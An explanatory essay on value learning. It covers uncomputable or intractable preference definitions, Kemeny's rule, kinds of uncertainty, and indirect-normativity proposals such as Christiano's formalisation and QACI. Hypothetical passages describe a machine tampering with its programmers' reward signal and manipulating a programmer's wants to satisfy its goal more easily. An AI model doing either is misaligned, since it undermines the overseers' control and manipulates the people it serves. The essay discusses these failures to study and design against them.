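# Preferences that are defined but cannot be computed: uncertainty by unactionable definition in value learning

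## A preference that is defined but cannot be computed

Value learning is artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines that learn what to value from evidence about people, instead of having a designer write the values in. Such a machine usually has to learn a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes those people prefer. For each action, the machine multiplies the number of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this picture "preferentist" and criticises it. The picture assumes that somebody can find out which number the rule gives to an outcome, which may not be feasible even when the rule is exact.

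Suppose a designer wants a machine to rank outcomes as a certain hundred people would rank them after ten thousand years of informed and unhurried discussion. If that description fixes one answer for every pair of outcomes, the designer has a specification, which is a statement that fixes the right answer whether or not anyone can work it out. A machine that must choose between two hospital budgets this afternoon needs a procedure, which is a series of steps that yields the answer with the time, data and computing power actually available. "Unactionable definition" describes a specification for which nobody knows a feasible procedure. Much of the doubt it leaves is logical uncertainty, which means not knowing what follows from what one already knows because one lacks the computing power to work it out. The ideal video-game player in *Embedded Agency* (2019) has no such uncertainty because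 he can hold the whole game in his head.

Definitions of this kind appear in ordinary discussions of values. In a thread under the forum post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, one participant offers a "pseudo-definition" of a person's values as what the speaker would conclude they are after a lot of time to reflect and gather information, but adds that this is no use to somebody still reflecting. An essay on *value uncertainty* uses "idealised" for uncertainty about what someone's values would become under such a process. According to the essay, limited computing power may make the result impossible or highly impractical to work out, but the process could be approximated by learning more, or by forecasting what simulations of the person would say after long study. The essay also describes its key terms as hard to specify, so the definition may be less complete than it looks.

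### Defining without computing

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah deliberately separates defining the behaviour that people would want from an AI system, which he calls the "specification problem", from computing that behaviour, which he regards as the whole of AI safety and sets aside. He therefore allows hopelessly impractical schemes that assume infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human, provided that they would determine what the system does under those assumptions. He prefers a definition that looks as if it could run efficiently, but does not require one. The existing attempts he lists include indirect normativity, which specifies values by reference to a process such as idealised reflection instead of listing them, and HCH, an imagined hierarchy in which a person answers questions with the help of copies who can consult further copies.

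Ambitious value learning is one candidate solution. The machine infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. Imitation could at best match what people do, whereas this approach aims to capture what they care about, so that a more capable machine could do better by them than they would themselves. The setting assumes unlimited data and computing power. In reply to a question, Shah confirmed that the data include how a person behaves when placed in an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment with false memories of her life so far. Several practical problems arise only when data and computing power are limited: the machine may have to act on a half-learned utility function, meet situations unlike those it learned from, or settle on a worse solution because its search got stuck.

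Some definitions have problems that unlimited resources would not solve. A commenter objected that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values, so a collection of simulated lives need not add up to one consistent utility function. Shah did not plan to tackle this. He suggested starting from the present person with her real memories intact, and granted that anybody who thinks new experiences make a new person with new values has a good reason to give up on finding a true human utility function. He also offered a thin argument that a suitable function exists: rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes that sequence optimal. Another participant found this as obscure as the idea it was supposed to replace, because the ranking would consist largely of difficult judgement calls, with no practical standard for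 getting them right. This objection seems correct about whether anybody could use the function, but it does not bear on whether the function exists.

It is disputed whether anyone has met even Shah's relaxed standard. Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, claims that nobody has proposed satisfactory pseudocode, even in principle, that takes in a description of the universe or a stream of observations and returns ideal values. The claim also covers the more modest goal of identifying a task such as making a single strawberry by nanotechnology, with few side effects, and then stopping. One definition it discusses is easy to write. The utility of an outcome is U1 if a future signal from the programmers reads 1, and U2 if it reads 2. But a machine with this goal has a reason to tamper with the signal to get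 whichever reading is easier to satisfy. Pseudocode is a stricter test than an English sentence, which can rely on the reader to interpret words like "reflection". The sentence about the hundred deliberators would fail this test as it stands, and its author would have to complete the definition before anyone could work out what it would take to use it.

### No program, no data, no time

Even a finished definition can lack a procedure, for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

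For some clearly defined preferences, no algorithm can compute the utility. Suppose a machine runs forever and may press a button on any day. The utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. Demski uses a similar example in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* to ask what it means for a rational agent to have preferences. A program given a full description of the machine and its surroundings could simulate them and return 1 once the machine presses the button. If the machine never does, the simulation runs forever without establishing that the utility is 0, because even after a million days the press might come on the next.

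Even a cleverer program cannot solve this problem in every case. Suppose a program D could. An engineer could then build a machine that runs D on its own description, presses the button if D returns 0, and never presses it if D returns 1. Either way, D is wrong about that machine. This is essentially Alan Turing's 1936 argument about whether programs halt, and it shows that the utility function is uncomputable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Individual cases can still be easy. If somebody has welded the button in place, the utility is obviously 0.

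A preference may also be impossible to compute because data are missing, even if the program is short and quick. Suppose the definition refers to a complete scan of a person's brain, detailed enough to settle which of two outcomes she would choose, and the program reads the choice off the scan. No instrument can make such a scan of a living person, and a faster computer would not help. Arbital's function from a full description of the material universe to "value" needs a still larger input. So does the goal of having as many paperclips as possible in the far future, though it is easy to state. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) points out that the output of that utility function is plainly a single number, and that the difficulty lies in what its input should be. A machine can use its own forecast of the far future as the input, but the resulting number is only as good as the forecast.

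Finally, an algorithm can exist, with all its inputs available, and still require more computation than anyone could carry out. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable. The limit depends partly on the deadline. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) reports a distinction that the philosopher Isaac Levi drew in 1990 between people who could reconcile their conflicting values in principle, but not in the time a decision allows, and people whose values may be fundamentally incommensurable. A later deadline might help the first group but not the second.

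Nobody has the necessary facts about the hundred deliberators' minds, and simulating ten thousand years of their conversation in enough detail to trust the verdict would presumably take far more computing power than exists. Voting theory offers a simpler case, in which the data are complete, a correct program is easy to write, and the only obstacle is the amount of computing required.

### Five voters and three options

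Five people have to agree on a ranking of three options. Three rank them A>B>C, and two rank them B>C>A. Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny introduced in 1959, specifies the group's preference. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) calls it probably the most famous method of combining rankings. The rule selects the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, where one disagreement is one voter who puts one pair of options in the opposite order.

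Ranking A above B contradicts two voters, and ranking B above A contradicts three. The counts are the same with C in place of B. All five voters place B above C, so ranking B above C contradicts none of them, and ranking C above B contradicts all five. These counts are enough to score all six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Disagreements on A and B | On A and C | On B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
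| A>B>C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B>A>C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B>C>A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A>C>B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C>A>B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| C>B>A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Kemeny's rule picks A>B>C, with 4 disagreements, and so A wins.

A much quicker method is the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. A gets 3×2 + 2×0 = 6 points, B gets 3×1 + 2×2 = 7, and C gets 3×0 + 2×1 = 2, so B wins. The full Borda order, B>A>C, has 5 disagreements, only one more than the minimum, but it puts the wrong option first under Kemeny's rule. Many people would defend B as the better compromise, and they may be right, but a designer who specified Kemeny's rule and installed the Borda count to save time has built a machine that does not meet the specification. The mistake is visible here because all six possible rankings fit in a small table.

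### What the exact answer costs

There are n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 ways to rank n options. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, and a computer that scores a billion rankings a second can score them all in under four thousandths of a second. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, which would take the same computer about 77 years.

A program doesn't have to try every ranking, though. Some option comes last in the best ranking, and the options above it must be in their own best order, because otherwise rearranging them would improve the whole. The program can therefore find the best order of every pair, use those results to find the best order of every set of three, and so on. In the five-voter example, the best orders of the pairs have 2 (A>B), 2 (A>C) and 0 (B>C) disagreements with the voters. Placing C last gives the 2 disagreements for the pair above it, plus 2 from the voters who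 prefer C to A and 0 from those who prefer C to B, for a total of 4. Placing A last gives 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 and placing B last gives 2 + 2 + 5 = 9, so the minimum is 4, as before.

*Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) uses a table of this sort, with one entry for every non-empty set of options, or 2^m − 1 entries for m options. For twenty options, that means 1,048,575 entries instead of 2.4 × 10^18 rankings. But the table still grows exponentially. It doubles with each added option, and at sixty options it has more than 10^18 entries.

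There is strong reason to think that no method avoids such growth on every input. *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) gave the first proof that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard. As a yes-or-no question, the problem is whether some ranking has at most k disagreements. Any such ranking proves that the answer is yes, and a computer can check it quickly by counting the disagreements. NP is the class of questions for which a yes has a short proof that can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Researchers have looked for a fast method for NP-hard problems for half a century without finding one, and most believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

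A similar result holds for another voting rule, by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). Bartholdi's web page *Voting and social choice* notes that under this rule, a candidate's term of office might expire before anyone could determine that the candidate had won.

Kemeny's rule is hard to compute because of the number of options, and the number of voters hardly matters. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's ranking is optimal. By 2019 researchers had proved hardness for every larger fixed number of voters except three and five. Peters closed the gap in July 2026 with a proof for three voters. The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. It translates this problem into a set of ballots. Each point becomes a block of options that can stand in either of two orders,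 one for each group. Each link becomes a pair of further options that cause fewer disagreements when the ends of the link are in different groups. A fast method for finding the best ranking would therefore also find the best division quickly. OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the translation, and Peters simplified it. Madarasi (2026) reached the same result independently in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*.

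The result for three voters also holds for five. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings adds one disagreement for each pair of options, whichever way the final ranking orders that pair. Every possible ranking's total rises by the same amount, so the best ranking doesn't change. The problem can therefore be hard for a group the size of the one in the example, given enough options.

Recognising the right answer can be as hard as finding it. Madarasi proves that deciding whether a proposed ranking is optimal is coNP-complete even for three voters. If a ranking is not optimal, a better ranking is a short proof of that, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a ranking is optimal. A designer could therefore be handed the correct ranking and have no feasible way to confirm it.

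All these results concern the worst case. On the usual assumption, they rule out a method that is fast for every set of ballots, but they leave open how often the hard sets occur. The difficulty comes from majorities that form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Any ranking must go against at least one of these majorities, and when many circles overlap, it is hard to work out which majorities to override. The five voters above produce no circle. Majorities favour A over B, A over C and B over C, so the best ranking is A, B, C. More generally, Madarasi notes that if more than two thirds of the voters agree on the order of every pair, circles cannot arise and the best ranking is quick to compute.

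Lv (2014), in *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms*, argues that NP-hardness may be a poor guide to the difficulty of cases met in practice, and reports that an exact method ran efficiently on both real and randomly generated rankings. A hardness proof alone is therefore not enough reason to call a definition unusable. The implications for idealised reflection are less clear, because Lv could run a program on actual rankings, but nobody has a program for the hundred deliberators or a single case on which to time it.

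## How this differs from not knowing facts and from moral doubt

Someone who doesn't know which option is best may lack a fact, a calculation or a moral argument, or there may be no best option. These situations can feel alike, but different things would remove the doubt in each.

Suppose a committee ranks projects by Kemeny's rule. One ballot is still in a sealed envelope, and the chair doesn't know which project will win. Her uncertainty is factual, and she can remove it by opening the envelope and reading the ballot.

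The following year she has every ballot, but there are sixty projects. The ballots and the rule already determine the result, so learning more about the members would not help her. She faces logical uncertainty because she still has to compute the result, and she may have no way to do so.

Now suppose she knows that Kemeny's rule and the Borda count pick different winners, and she knows who each winner is. If she still wonders which rule the committee ought to use, her uncertainty is moral. More ballots or calculations would not settle it. Arguments about what makes a collective choice fair are relevant, though they may not lead everyone to agree.

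Finally, suppose that three members submit the ballots A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Each of these rankings has four disagreements with the ballots, and each of the other three possible rankings has five, so Kemeny's rule leaves a three-way tie. The chair can draw lots or give somebody a casting vote, but either method adds to the rule, which does not determine a single winner here. This is indeterminacy, the absence of a single right answer even for someone who knows all the facts and their consequences. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls it fuzziness.

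| Kind of doubt | The committee's case | What removes it | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual uncertainty | One ballot is still sealed | Observation | More computation on the open ballots |
| Logical uncertainty | All ballots are open, but there are sixty projects | Computation | More facts about the members |
| Moral uncertainty | Kemeny's rule and the Borda count give different winners | Moral argument, if anything does | Checking either result again |
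| Indeterminacy | Three rankings tie | A decision | More facts or computation |

A reasoner with exactly the chair's information and no limit on computation would know the winner among the sixty projects but not the contents of the sealed envelope. This test separates computation from observation, which can be hard to tell apart because the chair would read the computed result off a screen, and reading is a kind of observation. By this test, an unactionable definition can involve factual as well as logical uncertainty. The definition that refers to a complete brain scan involves both.

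### The remote digit of pi

Probability theory works well for the sealed envelope. A standard Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and rules some of them out with each observation. But under the axioms, every logical truth has a probability of 1, and a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the chair is certain of the ballots and the rule, she must also be certain of whatever they imply together. Her probability that project 17 wins must therefore be 1 if they imply it and 0 if they don't. She can't put it at 1 in 60, because the same ballots give the same result under the same rule in every possible world.

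Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for knowing every consequence of one's beliefs. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent who lacks it. She is certain of the mathematical description that picks out her universe, but uncertain about most of what the description implies.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory of personal probability, pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking responded to this problem in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) by relaxing the theory.

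Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the digit is 7. Someone with no idea of the digit might give each possibility a probability of 1/10 and pay $1 for the ticket, although the axioms imply that it is worth either $10 or nothing. The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that together lose money in every possible world. A bookmaker who has worked out that the digit is 3 could sell her the ticket on 7 for $1 and buy a matching ticket on 3 from her for $1. The payments cancel, and she is certain to owe him $10.

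Hacking replies that a world counts as possible if the person has not yet ruled it out. He calls such worlds personally possible. A world in which the digit is 7 is mathematically impossible, but it is personally possible until she does the calculation, and in that world she wins $10 from the bookmaker. Her bets therefore do not lose in every personally possible world, and she may reasonably give each digit a probability of 1/10. Doing the calculation then rules out worlds, just as opening an envelope does.

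People should still do easy calculations. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice, and raises it if the information might change the choice. Hacking saw that the theorem also applies to information people get by reasoning. If the bettor may name any digit and wins $10 for the right one, a guess is worth $1 on average and a computed answer is worth $10. She should compute the digit if doing so costs less than $9.

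Hacking's repair allows for logical uncertainty, but a machine would also need sensible probabilities to start from. *Embedded Agency* explains why these are hard to supply. No program can assign probabilities that fit all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, such as arithmetic. If a program starts from an inconsistent assignment and updates on whatever it proves, its probabilities may swing wildly instead of settling. Logical induction, a method from 2016, is an early attempt to do better.

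### Doubt about which theory is right

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty usually have a different problem in mind, in which someone knows the relevant facts but not which moral theory is right. Suppose ten billion people live on Earth with a well-being of 8 each, and a new technology would let five billion more live on another planet with a well-being of 7. Total well-being would rise from 80 billion to 115 billion, and average well-being would fall from 8 to about 7.7. Utilitarians who care about the total would welcome the technology, and those who care about the average would oppose it.

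William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord address this problem in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). When theories score options on a common scale, the book recommends multiplying each theory's score by one's confidence in the theory and adding up the results. Suppose someone has 60% confidence in the total view, which gives the technology a score of +10, and 40% in the average view, which gives it −20. The sum is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she should reject the technology. For theories that only rank options, the book proposes a form of the Borda count in which each theory's points are weighted by one's confidence in it.

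Their method requires knowing what each theory implies about each option, which we can't work out from an unactionable definition. A designer could be fully confident that a machine should follow the verdict of the hundred deliberators. That theory would then have a weight of 100%, leaving no moral uncertainty in the book's sense, but nobody could compute its score for either hospital budget. The designer could estimate the missing scores, but would need other evidence to do so, because confidence in the theory is not evidence about what it implies.

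### Sotala's and Aird's classifications

In *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, Kaj Sotala is also dissatisfied with talk of being unsure "which theory is right", and divides moral uncertainty by its source. Descriptive uncertainty is about how to describe a person's existing values most accurately, since people have no conscious access to the mental machinery that produces them. A solution would extract that machinery, or build a system that arrives at the same values another way. Epistemic uncertainty is about whether someone would change her values if she knew more. For example, people who want to jail anyone who eats five-sided fruit might relent on learning that the fruit is harmless and makes people happier. Intrinsic uncertainty arises when parts of a mind favour different basic principles, such as loyalty to a friend and the common good.

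An unactionable definition doesn't fit into just one category of this scheme. Extracting the machinery is mostly a factual problem, but working out what it would produce in a new case is a logical one. Sotala's epistemic kind also covers both. He links it to the phrase "if we knew more, thought faster" in coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine should act on what humanity would wish under better conditions. Sotala's remedy is to find out more about the world, which would help us know more but not think faster. The hundred deliberators could have every relevant fact on the first day and still need ten thousand years to think about them.

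In the comments, one reader proposed renaming intrinsic uncertainty "not finished computing". Sotala objected that some conflicts might never be resolved unless the person removed or rewrote part of her mind. The reader then cited models of decision-making in the brain in which evidence and random noise accumulate until one option wins. Even if the evidence favours neither option, the noise eventually produces a choice with probability 1. Sotala answered that someone may act and still be torn about whether she acted rightly, and gave his own career as an example. His answer seems right, also because a choice decided only by noise in such a model could go the other way on a second run from the same starting point, which makes it more like drawing lots than finishing a calculation.

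In an essay on *value uncertainty*, Michael Aird classifies doubts by whose values are in question and when. Present uncertainty is about what someone values now, when several sets of values would explain her behaviour. For example, Kasparov could have lost to the chess computer Deep Blue because he wanted to, unless we take his abilities into account. Informational uncertainty is about what someone would value with better knowledge or more experience. A man might refuse refried beans because they look like sewage, but change his mind if he tried them. Predictive uncertainty is about what someone's values will actually become, whether for good or bad reasons, including misinformation and hormones.

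The hundred deliberators belong mainly under Aird's fourth heading, idealised uncertainty. This heading also includes the question of which consistent set of values is closest to a person's present, inconsistent ones. That question resembles Kemeny's problem of finding the ranking closest to a set of conflicting ballots, and its answer may be just as hard to compute. Informational uncertainty can also be unactionable if the relevant knowledge would take too long to absorb.

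Aird keeps value conflict separate from all four. Dana cares both about maximising welfare and about never violating anyone's rights. She may search for the value she "really" holds when she holds both. If a definition of her values includes both but gives no weights, cases where they clash are indeterminate, and a machine that treated them as unfinished calculations would search for an answer that doesn't exist.

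### One definition, several doubts

Part of the uncertainty about what these people would want after long reflection is factual. This part includes the hundred people's memories, temperaments and opinions at the start, and whatever information about the world they would receive during the discussion. Better instruments, interviews and records would reduce this part.

The logical part is what verdict the discussion would reach from those starting points under fixed rules. If the definition does fix the rules, a reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out the verdict without further observation. If the definition leaves open who speaks first and the verdict depends on it, there may be many verdicts, and somebody has to choose the speaking order or a way to combine the results.

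Whether the group's verdict should guide a machine is a normative question. It involves asking why the group should be these hundred people, why they should have ten thousand years rather than fifty, and which changes of mind count as reflection rather than indoctrination or fatigue. A perfect simulation would show what the group concluded, and perhaps how each member came to agree. But someone who thinks the group has no authority over everyone else could accept every detail of the simulation and still reject the verdict as a guide.

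### What the difference changes in practice

Where someone's probabilities come from may make little difference to the choice itself, because she can multiply them by utilities in the same way. But it affects what she should do about her doubt before choosing. Computing time can provide evidence about a logical question. The committee's chair can leave a program running over the weekend and know more on Monday, even if no new ballots arrive. Two machines with identical data can therefore have very different amounts of doubt, and a designer can't keep a machine uncertain about its values just by withholding data.

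People also have less authority on these questions than on their present wishes. If Alice leaves her studying to the last minute, she may know better than any observer whether she enjoys the pressure or simply puts things off. She doesn't have the same access to what she would want after ten thousand years of discussion. Her opinion about that is a forecast, which may be good because she knows herself well, but a stranger with a better model could predict more accurately. Yudkowsky, in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), imagines a calculator that constantly works on a question but cannot print the question out because it cannot inspect its own transistors, so asking it would not reveal the question.

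The definition may also depend on the reasoner's own choices, unlike the definition of a digit of pi. Yudkowsky compares two calculators on which somebody presses 2, + and 3. The first computes 2 + 3. The second computes its own output for those keys, so any number it returns is correct.

He thinks a machine with the goal "do what I want" could end up like the self-referring calculator. Suppose its utility is 20 if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. If X is scarce and Y is plentiful, like iron atoms, the machine does best by making the programmer strongly want iron, which satisfies the definition by changing what it refers to.

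Self-reference can also leave a question with no correct answer. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. A machine that published its forecast of the deliberators' verdict could have the same problem if they read the forecast and reacted against it. A designer can avoid much of this by tying the definition to people as they were before the machine started. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Tom McCabe asked whether a machine should calculate humanity's values once, at the start, or keep recalculating them as people change. Calculating them once removes the incentive to manipulate people, but it also ignores any honest change of mind they have later.

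### If morality is itself a computation

The fourfold test would lose one of its cases if moral questions were logical ones. Yudkowsky holds something close to this. On his account, "right" names a fixed question, roughly how to save people from harm, let them have more fun and control their own lives, and do a thousand other things that nobody can list in full. *By Which It May Be Judged* compares moral judgment to looking at a heap of two apples and a heap of three and comparing their product with the number 6. The product is 6 even though there is no 6 on the table. If he is right, a person in moral doubt resembles the chair with sixty projects, because the answer already follows from something fixed and neither of them has worked it out yet.

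Wei Dai's *Morality Isn't Logical* argues that moral thinking lacks the features that make mathematics trustworthy. Once someone has checked a proof in a consistent system, they need not worry that another proof will establish the opposite. People constantly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments, and they have no agreed way of checking them. Someone who heard the same arguments in a different order or mood might accept different conclusions, and for all anyone knows their moral thinking is a random walk. Dai grants that an algorithm can describe how a person thinks about morality, but the same is true of literary criticism.

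Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he was claiming that people's reasons for action have a description precise enough for a program to follow, and that any idealised version of them would too. He said he had not given such a description of morality. Another participant pointed out that the Pythagoreans reasoned badly about numbers and quarrelled over irrational ones, yet careful mathematics came later. Dai answered that he had never called careful moral reasoning impossible. He said that nobody knows how to do it yet, and that finding the right definition is harder than in decision theory, where one can at least expect it to be simple.

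Toby Ord's question under *Morality as Fixed Computation* is harder to avoid. If each person's "should" refers to a particular question, he asks what determines which question it is, and whether someone whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before the change or was mistaken at one of the two times. Suppose a woman undergoes a religious conversion. A computer could work out what her earlier and later outlooks each imply, but she would still have to ask which to follow, and it would not help if each outlook implied that she should follow it.

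Yudkowsky partly answers this by allowing moral arguments to change a person's values, and even what she counts as a moral argument, as long as all the changes develop from one starting point. The conversion would then be one more step to evaluate from that starting point. This turns much moral doubt into factual doubt about the starting point and logical doubt about where it leads. But it works only if the starting point leads to the same result regardless of the order of the arguments, and nobody has shown that it does. If different orders lead to different results, a program can report each one, but somebody still has to decide which one counts.

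## The view that the machine should be given the full definition

Some AI researchers think that a designer who has an exact definition of the right values should give it to the machine, even if nobody can compute what it implies. The machine would treat its own values like any other hard question, making its best estimate and acting on it. Its estimates should improve as it becomes a better reasoner, without anyone having to change the definition.

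These definitions are forms of indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying values by reference to a process instead of listing them. Yudkowsky proposed an informal precursor, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, then act where those wants agree. He described the idea in English and left open exactly how to improve each person and how to combine the results. Paul Christiano and Tamsin Leake have each tried to define something similar mathematically.

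### Christiano's person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum post that introduced the essay, he wrote that nobody would want to run a machine with these values, but that a precise definition at least lets critics state their objections concretely.

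Researchers record data from the brain of a person, H. The definition then describes a brute-force search through mathematical models for one that explains the recordings. Nobody has to run the search, because describing it is enough to fix which model it would find. That model determines how H would respond to anything she might see or hear.

The definition then gives H access to T, an ideal computer with unlimited power. Christiano thinks a mathematical description of a Turing machine (the standard model of a computer) or a version of Python with unlimited memory would be enough. H could first make herself a pleasant place to work, then create colleagues by copying herself, emulating other people or simulating worlds like Earth. They could take as long as they liked to decide what matters. Christiano proposes this because he thinks people who face a possible catastrophe should concentrate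 on surviving it and leave as much philosophy as they can to somebody with more time.

Finally, H outputs a single number, which the machine tries to make as high as possible. Unlike an ordinary utility function, Christiano's definition takes no input, but the machine's behavior can still affect the number. H and her colleagues can simulate our world, including the machine, and base the number on what the simulated machine does. Suppose they would output 0.9 if it cured a disease and 0.2 if it did nothing. The simulated machine runs the same program as the real one, so both make the same choice. A machine that understood this would cure the disease, because that choice makes the number 0.9.

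To reason like this, the machine has to consider the effects of its decision wherever its program runs, including in a simulation that exists only as part of a definition. Christiano had in mind updateless decision theory, whose agents choose this way. He hoped H could use the number to control the machine in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. One participant in the forum discussion doubted that a single number from a self-contained program could capture everything relevant about the world.

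### Leake's question from the past

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, explained a different construction, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), in a 2023 dialogue between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*. Leake and Persson set out the full mathematics in a companion post.

QACI starts with a procedure people would actually carry out, in which a computer generates a random file, perhaps several gigabytes long, and its user reads the file immediately. If the file contained a question, she would spend about a week on the question and save an answer. The file contains only noise, so she writes nothing. The definition refers to what she would have written if the file had contained a particular question.

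The definition has to locate the file without relying on words like "computer" or "user". It ranges over many possible universes, each a computation, and picks out pairs of short, fast programs. One program splits the complete state of a world into the file and everything else. The other reassembles the world with a different file of the same length. Suppose the state of a tiny world is 01101110 and the file is 101. The first program separates the third, fourth and fifth digits from the rest. The second can replace them with 000, giving 01000110. In a larger world, 101 would turn up in many places, but several gigabytes of random digits are unlikely to occur anywhere except on that computer and in copies of the file.

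Once the question is in place, the definition follows the laws of physics forward to the user's answer. The answer carries a signature, a long code that would be hard to forge or produce by accident. The definition favours the earliest matches after the question, to avoid picking up a forgery that a later AI might plant.

The answer is a mathematical function that scores each possible action between 0 and 1. Several candidate locations for the file usually remain, so the machine combines their scores, for example by averaging them, and gives more weight to the likelier locations. It then outputs the action with the highest expected score and stops. The action could be a computer command, which Leake expects would build and launch a better AI.

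A week is a short time to decide what a powerful machine should do, so the user can also answer with an expression that puts a new question and her notes into the original file. Another hypothetical version of her then starts the same week with those notes. A chain of a thousand such weeks would contain about nineteen years of work, although no version of her would live through more than one week. She could arrange the questions in a branching network, so that the work would continue if an accident stopped her in one of the weeks. She can also use the result of any mathematical expression in her answers, however much computation it takes, which gives her something like H's unlimited computer. Leake regards QACI as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition because it lets the user reflect for a long time.

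QACI scores actions, whereas most utility functions score outcomes. Leake and Persson see no clear benefit in scoring outcomes instead. However, Christiano suggests in *Indirect decision theory* that maximising the expected value of outcomes might be a useful principle for organising a whole system, in which case scoring actions may not be a satisfactory substitute.

### The 2021 definition

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, published another definition in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a machine to report what it knows. This definition starts with a real person today. She considers people who might exist a little later, including later versions of herself, and chooses one whose judgment she would rather rely on than her own. That person chooses another in the same way, and the choices form a chain. The utility function depends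 on what the last person in the chain would want.

In a later discussion, Christiano explained why he had moved away from the 2012 version. His main reason was that a machine might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He was also concerned, to a lesser degree, that H's circumstances would make her very unlike any real person, so she might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

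The people in the 2021 chain live in possible futures of the real world, where an AI protects them while they think. To estimate what they would want, a machine has to make fairly easy predictions about people, as well as the kind of predictions about the future that it would need anyway to gain power. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were hypothetical. Anyone in the chain could still delegate to a simulation like the one in the 2012 version if they thought that wise.

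A critic asked whether the machine could make these predictions, because the chain might lead to someone in a very unlikely future, and a machine can gain power by predicting only likely futures. Christiano replied that he would want the delegates to resemble people who will exist, and that the machine would reason about them abstractly without predicting any particular statement. This makes the task easier, but it may limit how much wiser the last person in the chain can be than the first.

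### The case for an exact target

An exact definition can give the machine a fixed target. If the machine's goal is instead to satisfy whatever people want at the time, it can succeed by changing what they want, as in Yudkowsky's example of the programmer and the iron atoms. QACI avoids this by using the user's answers from before the machine existed.

This need not fix today's opinions forever. Leake argues that a reasonable user would ask for people to be able to keep examining their values and choosing which ones they endorse, not for everyone to watch the most popular television show of 2023. Someone raised a similar worry about the 2012 definition, which refers to a present-day brain although people might later modify themselves. Christiano replied that H could use her computer to simulate the minds people might become. In both versions, the person's conclusions can develop, but her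 ideas about how values should change stay fixed.

The other main argument is that a more capable reasoner would be better at pursuing an exactly defined goal. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) uses this argument to defend QACI against the objection that nobody could compute it. The essay predicts that a sufficiently advanced AI will learn what people value whether or not it cares, because people are part of the world it is trying to understand. The designer only has to give it a goal that refers to those values. If the machine can work out what an enormous calculation would produce, it can act on the result without running the calculation. A commenter compared such a goal to the phrase "the contents of the box in front of me", which refers to something definite even if the speaker doesn't know what is inside.

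The argument gives a good reason not to reject a definition merely because nobody can compute it. But a better reasoner would also be better at pursuing a mistaken definition. The essay acknowledges this and says the machine would recognise that the designers had failed to refer to their values and maximise something other than those values. Easily computed stand-ins have the same problem, but people can inspect some of their results before relying on them.

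### Could a limited machine use the definition?

Christiano's original defence was that a machine could have well-founded beliefs about H's number without knowing exactly how to calculate it. People already suspect that torturing humans would lower the number. A machine that could reason as well as people would suspect this too, and would avoid torture.

A critic in the forum discussion asked what would happen if the designer replaced the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would begin with a brute-force search for the data that match the code, so the final number would be the same. People would still expect torture to lower that number, because they know whose brain is involved. But a machine that had only the formula could not even discover that it concerned a person. The critic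 had no strong argument that a machine could not build a usable model of a human from the original recordings, but thought it implausible that an early machine could do so with the computing power it might have.

Christiano replied that the machine could notice how well people predict one another, and copy their methods or ask them. The critic wondered how it could ask useful questions if nobody can define "torture" formally. This seems less of a problem if the machine understands ordinary language and knows where its definition came from. Leake and Persson plan for this by supplying an explanation of QACI, a copy of Wikipedia and perhaps a language model along with the formula. The machine would still need good reasons to believe that the explanation correctly describes the mathematics.

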